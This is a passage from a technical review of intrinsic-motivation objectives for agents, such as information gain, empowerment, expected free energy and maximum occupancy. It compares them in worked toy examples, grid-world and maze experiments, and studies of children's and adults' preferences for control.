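| Static in the state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

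Information gain is the same for both constants, because it doesn't matter when the agent learns the number. Predictive information is positive only if the first reading reveals something about the second, so it drops to zero for the late constant, which appears only once. The alternating lamp has predictive information, because its first reading determines its second, but no information gain, because its unknown start is a hidden state and observing it tells the agent nothing about Θ.

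The switch has 1 bit of empowerment and no other positive score, because the other objectives take the second action as fixed.

For any two of information gain, predictive information, empowerment and the flat version of expected free energy, there is a pair of rooms that they rank in opposite orders. Expected free energy without the risk term never reverses another objective's ranking of two rooms here, but only because it gives six of the rooms the same value. An agent that used it would avoid the broken sensor but have no reason to prefer any one of the other rooms.

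### Noise in the sensor and noise in the state

The two rooms with static produce the same observations, two independent fair coin flips, whatever the agent does. Yet moving the noise from the sensor to the state raises both versions of expected free energy by 2 bits. This moves the room from the worst of the seven to a tie for the best in the version without the risk term, and from a tie for the worst to the best in the version with flat preferences.

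This happens because of what each formula treats as known. In the room with the broken sensor, an agent that knows the state still can't predict the readings, so all 2 bits are ambiguity. In the room with the random lamp, the coin flips determine the state. Knowing the state would remove all uncertainty about the readings, so the same 2 bits count as information about the state.

There are two more ways to describe the same observations. In one, a smudged camera reports the random lamp's state correctly 80% of the time. In the other, the room plays back two coin flips recorded in advance, and the recording is the unknown parameter.

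| Where the model puts the noise | Information gain about Θ | Predictive information | Empowerment | Risk deleted | Preferences flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Partly sensor, partly state | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.444 | 0.556 |
| State | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Parameters | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns always differ by 2 bits, the entropy of the observations. Predictive information and empowerment don't change, because they depend only on the probabilities of observations given actions. The other three scores depend on the model's explanation of those observations, and no amount of data from the room can show which explanation is right. A designer who chooses one of these three must therefore also justify where noise enters the model.

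Furutanpey and Dustdar's noise penalty gives the random lamp a value of −1 bit at their setting of λ = 0.5, compared with 2 bits for the flat version, so their agent would stay out. They say that the terms of their objective correspond to those of expected free energy, but that the two objectives are not identical.

The difference grows with repeated visits. After one visit the agent knows the constant, and both rooms with a constant become equivalent to the dark room. The same happens to the alternating lamp if it keeps running while the agent is away. The switch keeps its 1 bit of empowerment, and the random lamp keeps its 2 bits. An agent that maximises information gain about Θ eventually becomes indifferent, and one that maximises empowerment stays at the switch. One with flat preferences watches the random lamp forever, which is another form of the noisy-television problem.

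The comparison also depends on the number of readings. With n readings, the random lamp is worth n bits to the agent with flat preferences, while an unknown constant is still worth at most 1 bit. With a single reading, the lamp and the constant would tie, and the late constant would be indistinguishable from a dark room.

The double counting described earlier can also change the ranking. Biehl and colleagues write expected free energy separately for each time step but information gain jointly for all time steps. If we sum the flat version over the two steps without updating the agent's beliefs in between, the repeated constant and the alternating lamp each score 2 bits instead of 1, which ties them with the random lamp.

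### Three agents in an energy-limited world

In September 2026, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared expected free energy, empowerment and the maximum occupancy principle in one simulated world. The agent moves on a 5 × 5 grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy and a meal adds 15. The agent can store at most 30 units, and it dies when it has none left. It always knows its position and energy, but it can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. At each step, a full source empties with a probability of 0.2, and an empty one refills with the same probability.

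The maximum occupancy principle, as mentioned earlier, rewards varied actions and states. If b stands for the agent's position, energy and beliefs about the food, the value of a situation in bits is

V(b) = log₂ Σₐ 2^(β · H(b′ | b, a) + γ · E[V(b′)])

where γ is the discount on later steps, here 0.99. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set β to zero, so only variety in the actions counts. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(γ · E[V(b′)]), which favours actions that keep many later choices open. Five equally likely actions are worth 2.32 bits per step, so an endless life is worth at most 232 bits. Death has a value of zero, so the agent eats although nothing in its objective mentions food.

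The free-energy agent has the same discount and prefers all combinations of position and energy equally, except that death has a preference of one in a million. It chooses actions by the softmax rule, and a larger factor d makes the choice less random. The empowerment agent maximises its five-step empowerment.

The occupancy agent travelled back and forth between the sources, while the empowerment agent stayed near one. The free-energy agent settled at one source when d was large, and explored more but died sooner when d was small. At d = 0.8, which the table includes, it lived about as long as the occupancy agent and chose its actions with similar randomness.

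| Measure | Occupancy agent | Free energy, d = 0.8 | Free energy, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips between sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 | almost none |
| Time on a source | 26% | 41% | 99.8% |
| Time two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% | – |

The average lifespan of the free-energy agent rose from 539 steps at d = 0.5 to 4,883 at d = 10. Over the same range, the entropy of its position fell from about 3.9 to 1.0 bits. Equal use of all 25 cells would give 4.64 bits. The occupancy agent covered more of the grid than any free-energy agent with a similar lifespan. It wandered when its energy was above about 15 and headed for food below that.

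Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute the free-energy agent's attachment to one source to food and reliable observations. Their formulas give a rough estimate of how strong this attraction is. At every step the agent gets one reading about each source, and the reading is a coin flip unless the agent is on that source. Ambiguity is therefore 2 bits on an ordinary cell and 1 bit on a source. An agent that stays on a source is also only 80% sure whether it will find food at the next step, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about its next energy level. Because its preferences are flat, this uncertainty lowers the risk by the same amount. Each step on a source thus scores about 1.72 bits better than a step elsewhere, even if the agent isn't hungry.

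This advantage never wears off, because the food keeps changing at random. The source resembles the room with static in the state. Walking to the other source means crossing seven cells without food, which loses the agent about 12 bits if we ignore the discount and the danger of starving. Equal preferences for all positions also don't make the agent visit them equally often, because the risk term compares preferences with the prediction for a single step, and an agent that knows exactly where it will be has the same positional risk on every cell.

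Belikov anticipates this kind of confusion in a proposed predator–prey world, where an agent might follow prey for reasons unrelated to its energy. Belikov would measure the energy level at which the agent starts moving steadily towards prey, and how long its energy takes to recover from its lowest point. By that test, an agent that stays on its food at every energy level isn't regulating its energy, however long it lives. Belikov has not yet reported results.

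Several choices limit what follows from the comparison, and the most important one for the free-energy agent is the penalty for dying. A preference of one in a million implies a total penalty of 1,993 bits, since a dead agent stays dead. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 144 bits, which corresponds to a preference of 0.37. They explain that the agent then both survives and explores. With the 1,993-bit penalty, the agent lived much longer but used a smaller part of the grid, and with no penalty it could even prefer starving. The choice of penalty hardly matters when d is large, so the attachment to one source is a solid result. When d is small, the trade-off partly reflects a penalty that doesn't match the agent's stated preferences.

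The empowerment agent looks only five steps ahead, which is too short a horizon to take the other source into account, while the other two agents have an effective horizon of about 100 steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that empowerment is qualitatively similar to active inference, but the resemblance may come from the short horizon and from a world in which one place offers food, control and information. In the seven rooms, control and information are in different places.

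They also rounded beliefs to steps of 0.1 so they could calculate values for every situation in advance. A grid ten times finer gave nearly the same occupancy values in three sample situations. They report no such check for the other two objectives.

A second version of the world, in which visits were supposed to deplete the food, gave similar results. But with the listed settings, a full source empties with probability 0.2 whether or not the agent is there. Unless the list contains an error, the two versions are the same and the second adds no evidence.

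Mylonas and Moreno-Bote present the occupancy agent as having no parameter to tune, in contrast to d. But it has β and the discount, and it relies on the assumption that death leaves a single action. It did best on travel and coverage of the grid, which are close to what its objective rewards.

### Exploration and empowerment in a T-maze

If an agent minimises expected free energy, its empowerment may rise as a side effect. Wilson and colleagues tested this idea in April 2026 with a small T-maze. One side has cheese and the other gives a shock. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue, which shows an arrow pointing to the cheese. Once the agent finds either the cheese or the shock, it sees only that from then on.

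Before the first move, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. It has three actions, but left and right each lead to cheese or a shock with equal probability, so they count as one. After it sees the arrow, the three actions lead to three different observations, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If it goes left or right first, its empowerment falls to zero, because nothing it does afterwards changes what it sees.

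The free-energy agent looks only one step ahead and visits the cue for the 1 bit of information there, so its empowerment rises. Wilson and colleagues conclude that a designer need not add empowerment as a separate objective, because minimising free energy already leads to accurate beliefs and preserves the capacity to form them. Their own maze casts doubt on the claim that this capacity is preserved. After the cue, the agent goes to the cheese and enters the trap, so its empowerment goes from 1 bit to 1.585 bits and then to zero. An agent that maximised empowerment would also visit the cue but would then stay there.

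The first step holds only for some choices of hidden states. Wilson and colleagues give both side arms a single state that produces cheese or a shock at random. The uncertainty then counts as sensor noise, so going left or right has zero information gain. But the trap has to repeat the first observation, so something in the maze must record it. If the hidden state is the position of the cheese, one look in either arm reveals it, and each of the three first actions provides 1 bit. The agent then needs a preference, such as a strong aversion to shocks, to choose the cue.

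The measured rise also depends on what counts as an observation. In the T-maze of pymdp, a software library for active inference, the agent observes its position, the reward and the context, which gives 24 possible combinations. Each action leads to its own set of observations from the start, so empowerment is already at its maximum and visiting the cue can't increase it. Wilson and colleagues therefore built a maze with only four observations. They also suggest computing empowerment and information gain only for the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. This would direct exploration towards what matters to the agent, but it would make the objectives depend on the agent's preferences.

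Wilson and colleagues fixed the agent's beliefs by hand to match the true maze and calculated empowerment one step ahead. The result is a worked example of knowledge increasing control, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when an agent has to learn.

### Knowledge seekers in a maze

In the oldest of these comparisons, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) ran simplified versions of the three knowledge-seeking agents described earlier. The environment is a 10 × 10 maze in which the agent sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile has a dispenser that gives a reward 75% of the time, and it looks like an empty tile until it gives one. The agents plan six steps ahead by sampling 600 possible futures for each decision.

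*AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) reports the detailed results, averaged over 50 runs with two models. In the location model, the agent knows the maze and is uncertain only about where the dispenser is. In the tile model, it has a separate belief about each tile and must also discover the walls. The table gives the percentage of reachable tiles that each agent visited within 200 steps, with the standard deviation between runs.

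| Agent | Location model | Tile model |
|---|---|---|
| KL (information gain) | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Shannon (entropy) | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The KL agent explored most with both models, but its results differed between the models by about 22 percentage points, roughly twice its lead over the square agent. In the location model, an agent that finds the dispenser has nothing left to learn. The KL agent then values all actions equally and wanders at random, while the other two stay at the dispenser, which is the only remaining source of randomness. Part of the KL agent's lead with this model therefore comes from the tie-breaking rule rather than from seeking information. In the tile model, an agent that has found the dispenser can still learn from every unvisited tile.

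In a separate test, a tile next to the starting point produced random observations. The Shannon and square agents stayed to watch it, while the KL agent explored normally. This agrees with the theory, but the test doesn't cover a model that treats the noise as an unknown parameter.

The gap between the square and Shannon agents in the tile model probably has more to do with the planner than with the objectives. The planner divides all values by their largest possible range. Shannon surprise has no upper limit, so the programmer had to guess one, and a wrong guess makes the agent plan badly. The KL agent also used an approximation, because calculating the exact entropy of its beliefs about all tiles would have taken too long. The program instead used the entropy of a map of where a single dispenser might be.

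*AIXIjs* also shows how much a prior can matter, although with a reward-maximising agent. Aslanides gave this agent a strong initial belief that the neighbouring tiles were traps. The agent stayed in its corner for the whole run and never learned that the maze had no traps. The knowledge seekers all started with uniform priors, so their results don't show how they would perform with a misleading one.

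*From Curiosity to Competence* later compared information gain with a reward for reaching rarely visited states. The paper calls this reward novelty, but it is not the same quantity as novelty in active inference. Information gain led to more thorough exploration both in an agent that stored its model in tables and in Dreamer, which learns its model with neural networks.

One result from 2017 remains unexplained. In the maze with one dispenser, the Shannon and square agents collected more reward than the reward maximiser, although all three had the same prior, horizon and number of samples. The two entropy-seeking agents were partly lucky, because the only source of noise was also the only source of reward. But in theory no agent with the same beliefs should do better on average than the reward maximiser. Giving the reward maximiser 2,000 samples instead of 600 didn't help. Aslanides considered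 a bug in the planner implausible and left the question open. The thesis and the published paper also give conflicting results for the reward maximiser with the tile model. *AIXIjs*, the thesis, reports that it did considerably worse with that model, while Aslanides and colleagues report in the paper that it did significantly better.

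## Combining the objectives in one agent

None of the objectives did well in every room and grid of the previous section, which suggests giving one agent several of them. Since they're all in bits, a designer can add them without converting units, but still has to decide how much weight to give each one and how many steps to count it over.

### Equal units and unequal weights

For a single observation, the unweighted sum of the control and information terms in the three-part identity includes all the uncertainty except the noise. The reliable switch with unknown wiring therefore scores 1 bit before the agent tests it, all from the information term, and 1 bit afterwards, all from the control term. An agent that weights the two terms equally is indifferent between a switch it understands and one it has never tried.

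Over several steps, information gain runs out as the agent learns, whereas the agent can collect empowerment at every step. Suppose the agent stands at a working switch, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment per step. A door next to it leads to a room that displays a fixed number from 1 to 8, all equally likely, so reading the number gives 3 bits of information gain. Once inside, the agent cannot leave, and nothing in the room responds to it. The door locks after this step, so the agent has to decide now whether to enter.

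| Remaining steps | Total outside, in bits | Total inside, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 3 |

The preferred action changes when three steps remain, although the agent's beliefs and both formulas stay the same. If information has weight w, the agent goes in when 3w is greater than the number of remaining steps. With 100 steps left, w must exceed 33⅓. In this example, w is how many steps at the switch the agent would give up for one bit of knowledge. With an endless future and a discount γ, staying outside is worth 1/(1 − γ) bits, so at w = 1 the agent goes in only if γ is below ⅔.

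The lock causes the conflict. If the agent could walk back out, it would lose two steps at the switch and gain 3 bits, so it would go in regardless of how many steps remained. If the door stayed open but still worked only one way, the best plan would be to use the switch until the last step and then go in. An agent that always plans the same number of steps ahead (at least two) would never reach that last step, so it would never go in.

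For continuous sensors, the balance also depends on how much noise the designer assumes.

A derivation can fix the weights without justifying them. Millidge and colleagues extended their divergence objective to include a distribution over actions, and found an empowerment term and one they call filtering information gain, which is the information that the future provides about the past. For example, a rat that has pulled a lever would check which door is unlocked to find out what the lever did. Both terms have a weight of 1 because they come from splitting one logarithm. As with the earlier divergence, the agent also has to minimise the remaining terms, which can offset these two.

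### Sums, products, constraints and sequences

A weighted sum is only one way to combine two objectives. The table compares four rules for the one-way door.

| Rule | What the agent does | What the designer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Goes in if 3w exceeds the remaining steps | The weight and the horizon |
| Product at each step | Has no preference | Nothing, unless the factors have exponents |
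| Most information, with at least 0.5 bits of empowerment at every step | Stays outside | The minimum |
| Learning first, then control | Goes in and never has control again | When to switch |

A product doesn't need a weight, because multiplying either factor by a positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged. But the product is zero whenever either factor is zero, as it is outside the door, where there is nothing to learn, and inside, where there is no control. For the reliable switch, the product is zero before the agent has tried it, so an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to try an unknown switch. The product is positive while the agent is learning the wiring, for example 0.531 · 0.469 = 0.249 when the agent is 90% sure of it, and returns to zero once the agent has learned it.

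A constraint protects control however much information is behind the door, which is an advantage if the loss would be permanent. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, build a planner on constraints instead of rewards. Their agent maximises the probability κ of completing a goal before it violates a constraint:

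κ(x) = maxₐ [f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) · E κ(X′)]

Here f₁ is the probability that the agent completes the goal now without a violation, and f₂ is the probability that it neither completes the goal nor commits a violation. Empowerment justifies the agent's choice of goals, so the formula doesn't need a weight to trade off control against safety.

An agent can learn first and seek control later if learning doesn't destroy that control. *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (Magrans de Abril and Kanai, 2018) was an early attempt to combine curiosity and empowerment in this order. It describes curiosity as information flowing from the environment to the agent, and empowerment as the opposite flow. A curious agent first trained a neural network to predict the results of its movements in a simulated three-room apartment. A second agent then used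 this network to approximate empowerment, and moved close to the doors, where it had the most options.

The experiment shows that one model can serve both objectives, but no agent in it received both rewards. Magrans de Abril and Kanai left how to weight the two rewards to later work. Because the curiosity reward changes as the network learns, they also rescaled it by its running mean and standard deviation, so it was no longer in bits.

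The paper defines curiosity as the mutual information between the next state and the next action, given the current state and action. Under the true dynamics of its deterministic apartment, this is zero because the current state and action already fix the next state, so the reward in the experiment came from the networks' prediction errors. The curious agent also didn't clearly do better than a random one. When every episode began at a random place, the curious agent, which took half its actions at random, ended with a larger prediction error (0.87) than a purely random agent (0.67). When it took 90% of its actions at random, its error fell to 0.55.

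### Experiments with a sum and a product

*From Curiosity to Competence* gives one agent both rewards at every step, either added with equal weights or multiplied. The main test is a grid with walls, deadly lava, and ice on which the agent can't control where it ends up. The agent starts in a corner and has to pass a bottleneck of walls and lava. It can then reach a larger area by an icy shortcut or a longer, reliable route.

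The simpler of two agents knows its position and direction, and counts the outcomes of each action. The results over 10,000 steps and five runs were as follows.

- With information gain alone, it discovered the most states but often slipped from the ice into the lava.
- With empowerment alone, it stayed where it started and never died.
- With the sum, it explored most of the grid, avoided uncontrollable areas once it recognised them, and discovered more states per death than with information gain alone.

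The improvement is therefore in the balance between exploration and safety, not in exploration itself. The ratio also can't be used to rank an agent that never dies.

Judging by the formulas, an unweighted sum worked because information gain dominates it at first and fades as the agent learns, leaving empowerment. The agent's model initially assigns every next state the same probability, so an untried action has zero empowerment and a large expected information gain. With 400 combinations of position and direction, the gain would be about 8.5 bits, while one-step empowerment can't exceed 1.58 bits because the agent has only three actions. The designers set this shift from information gain to empowerment only implicitly, through the model's prior, and another prior would give a different schedule.

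The paper also uses "information gain" for a quantity other than I(O;Θ). For the simpler agent, it is the expected change in the prediction for the next try of the same action, which is the predictive information between two tries. For the first toss of the drawn coin, this would be 0.074 bits, whereas I(O;Θ) is 0.311 bits.

The second agent, Dreamer, learns its own representation of the state from images. Its information gain is the change in its belief about the current hidden state after it sees the image. Curiosity led this agent to fixate on randomly moving objects. The theory predicts this for information gain about states, which never runs out if the states change at random, although the paper describes the result as contrary to what one might expect from theory.

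The researchers trained Dreamer with intrinsic rewards in four kinds of grid (harmful or harmless, and deterministic or random), then tested it on new grids with external reward. Information gain did well in deterministic grids, and empowerment did well in random ones. The sum and the product of the two generally did at least as well as either alone. On the lava and ice grid, the combinations gave Dreamer a smaller advantage than they gave the simpler agent.

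### Reward and empowerment in one Bellman equation

External reward raises the same question of weights, and it also requires a recursion over future steps. Empowerment as the capacity of an n-step action sequence has no such recursion. Leibfried and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, avoid the problem by using the one-step mutual information under the policy π that the agent actually follows, added up over time:

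V(x) = max_π { α · E[R(x,A)] + β · I_π(A;X′ | x) + γ · E[V(X′)] }

The parameter α weights reward, β weights influence, and γ is the discount factor. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary reward maximisation. Setting α = 0, β = 1 and γ = 0 gives one-step empowerment.

The equation is harder to solve than an ordinary one because the best policy depends on q(a | x, x′), the probability that action a led from x to x′, and q depends on the policy. For a given q,

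π(a | x) ∝ 2^([α · R(x,a) + γ · E V(X′)]/β + E log₂ q(a | x, X′))

An inner loop alternates between updating q and π, as in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, and an outer loop updates V. Leibfried and colleagues prove that the optimal values are unique and that each outer update multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ.

They also propose a second method, in which the agent first learns a policy for empowerment alone and then receives that policy's one-step influence in each state as a bonus. Suppose one button turns a lamp on and gives a reward of 1, and another turns it off and gives nothing. If α = β = 1, the single-policy agent presses the rewarded button only ⅔ of the time, because its bonus measures the influence it actually has, which requires varying its actions. It averages 0.667 in reward and 0.918 bits of influence per press. With the second method, the bonus measures the influence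 the agent could have, which is 1 bit whichever button it presses, so it always presses the rewarded one.

Belikov notes that an agent rewarded for realised influence could stay in a relatively small area and keep switching among the many states it can reach there.

In a small grid, Leibfried and colleagues found the highest values in open areas when only influence counted, and near the goal when only reward counted. They also tested both methods on simulated robots, with ten runs per task. Both improved early learning on three pendulum tasks. On harder tasks, the single-policy method helped a four-legged robot, and the bonus helped a hopping robot and a humanoid. Neither was consistently better than SAC, a strong standard algorithm. Leibfried and colleagues say the two signals may conflict because the rewards favour states with little empowerment, and suggest changing the weights during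 training.

The equation doesn't include information gain, but a designer can add it in the same way, by adding w · I(O;Θ | A, b) to each step's reward, where b is the agent's belief, and having the agent plan over beliefs. The recursion still works because this term also adds up over steps, but the designer still has to choose w.

### Whether one objective can replace the other

A designer wouldn't need to choose weights if one objective already contained the useful part of the other. *Empowerment – an Introduction* suggested, and the reversed switch confirmed, that an agent that maximises empowerment can have a reason to explore if it anticipates how learning will change its model. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, an agent without this anticipation avoids a place that seems noisy because it expects little control there. The paper assumes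 the agent already has an exact model, so it doesn't test whether exploring such a place would help.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* comes closer to a test. Its agent predicts the result of each possible action, moves towards the highest-scoring result and updates its model as it goes. It learned its target behaviour from few interactions, without sampling every state. But its score includes the bonus for uncertainty described earlier, so the agent already combines two objectives.

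An agent that maximises future empowerment gives no value to the 3 bits it would gain by learning the number behind the one-way door, because nothing outside depends on that number. Future empowerment is therefore not enough. Now suppose the door works both ways and the number is the code for a panel outside. The panel allows one attempt and, if the code is correct, provides 3 bits of control per step. Guessing the code gives an expected 0.375 bits per step, so knowing it adds 2.625 bits at every later step. The same information gain can therefore add nothing to the agent's control or add 2.625 bits per step, so no constant weight on information gain can match its value for control.

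Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that an agent that learns an accurate causal model will "necessarily increase" its empowerment, and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate model. The one-way door is a counterexample to the first claim as well, because an agent that maximises information goes in, learns the number and permanently loses its 1 bit of control. Even when the agent gives up nothing to learn, learning can lower its believed empowerment, as with the switch that turned out to be broken. The robot that walks from the closet into the hall is a counterexample to the second claim, because it gains empowerment without learning anything.

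In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (October 2026) proposed a more limited use of empowerment, as an indicator of where exploration is likely to be useful. For instance, picking up a key lets an agent open a door to a new room. Their method estimates empowerment from recorded movements, without new interaction, and adds it as an extra term when the agent later learns to reach goals. They report better exploration in simulated tasks where rewards are rare.

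The premise is that a state with more possible futures needs more exploration. This is reasonable for an agent that knows little, but not for one in a large hall it already knows. The estimate also depends on the recordings. If nobody in them used the key, they contain no direct evidence of the control the key gives.

### How people trade control against variety

Yiu and colleagues also tested which kinds of control people prefer. They describe earlier research in which a ribbon connected a baby's foot to a mobile. The babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, which increases empowerment but reduces the immediate reward of seeing the mobile move. This behaviour doesn't show whether the babies were seeking empowerment or information, because alternating is also a good way to find out whether kicking moves the mobile.

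In the first study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines that turned one star into another. In one machine the slot determined the new star's size, another always made the same size, and the third made a random size. Participants then chose which machine they would keep to "work to make new things" and which they would keep to play with.

| Machine | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
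|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot determines the size | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
| Always the same size | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
| Random size | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

Some of these percentages were reconstructed from the published test statistics. For the random machine, the paper reports 66.7% of adults in the work condition, but the statistic corresponds to 6.7%.

With three slots, the first machine has an empowerment of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The other two have zero. Yiu and colleagues call one of these purely controllable, but its result doesn't depend on the slot. The preference for the first machine at work fits empowerment, but the larger share choosing the random machine in play doesn't. Since the same people answered both questions, a single fixed weight on control can't describe their choices.

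The study doesn't show that information gain explains the shift. Participants had already seen nine results from each machine, and someone who believed the third was random had little left to learn from it. Participants may have wanted variety for its own sake, or suspected a hidden pattern. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially sensitive to information gain, but also mention that the children's answers may just be noisier.

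A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, compared two machines that both produced varied stars. One let the user control size while brightness varied at random, and the other did the reverse. To make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the machine that controlled size. To make things brighter, 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the one that controlled brightness. People can therefore distinguish variation they control from variation they don't, but these questions gave them a goal, so the answers don't measure how much they value control without a goal.
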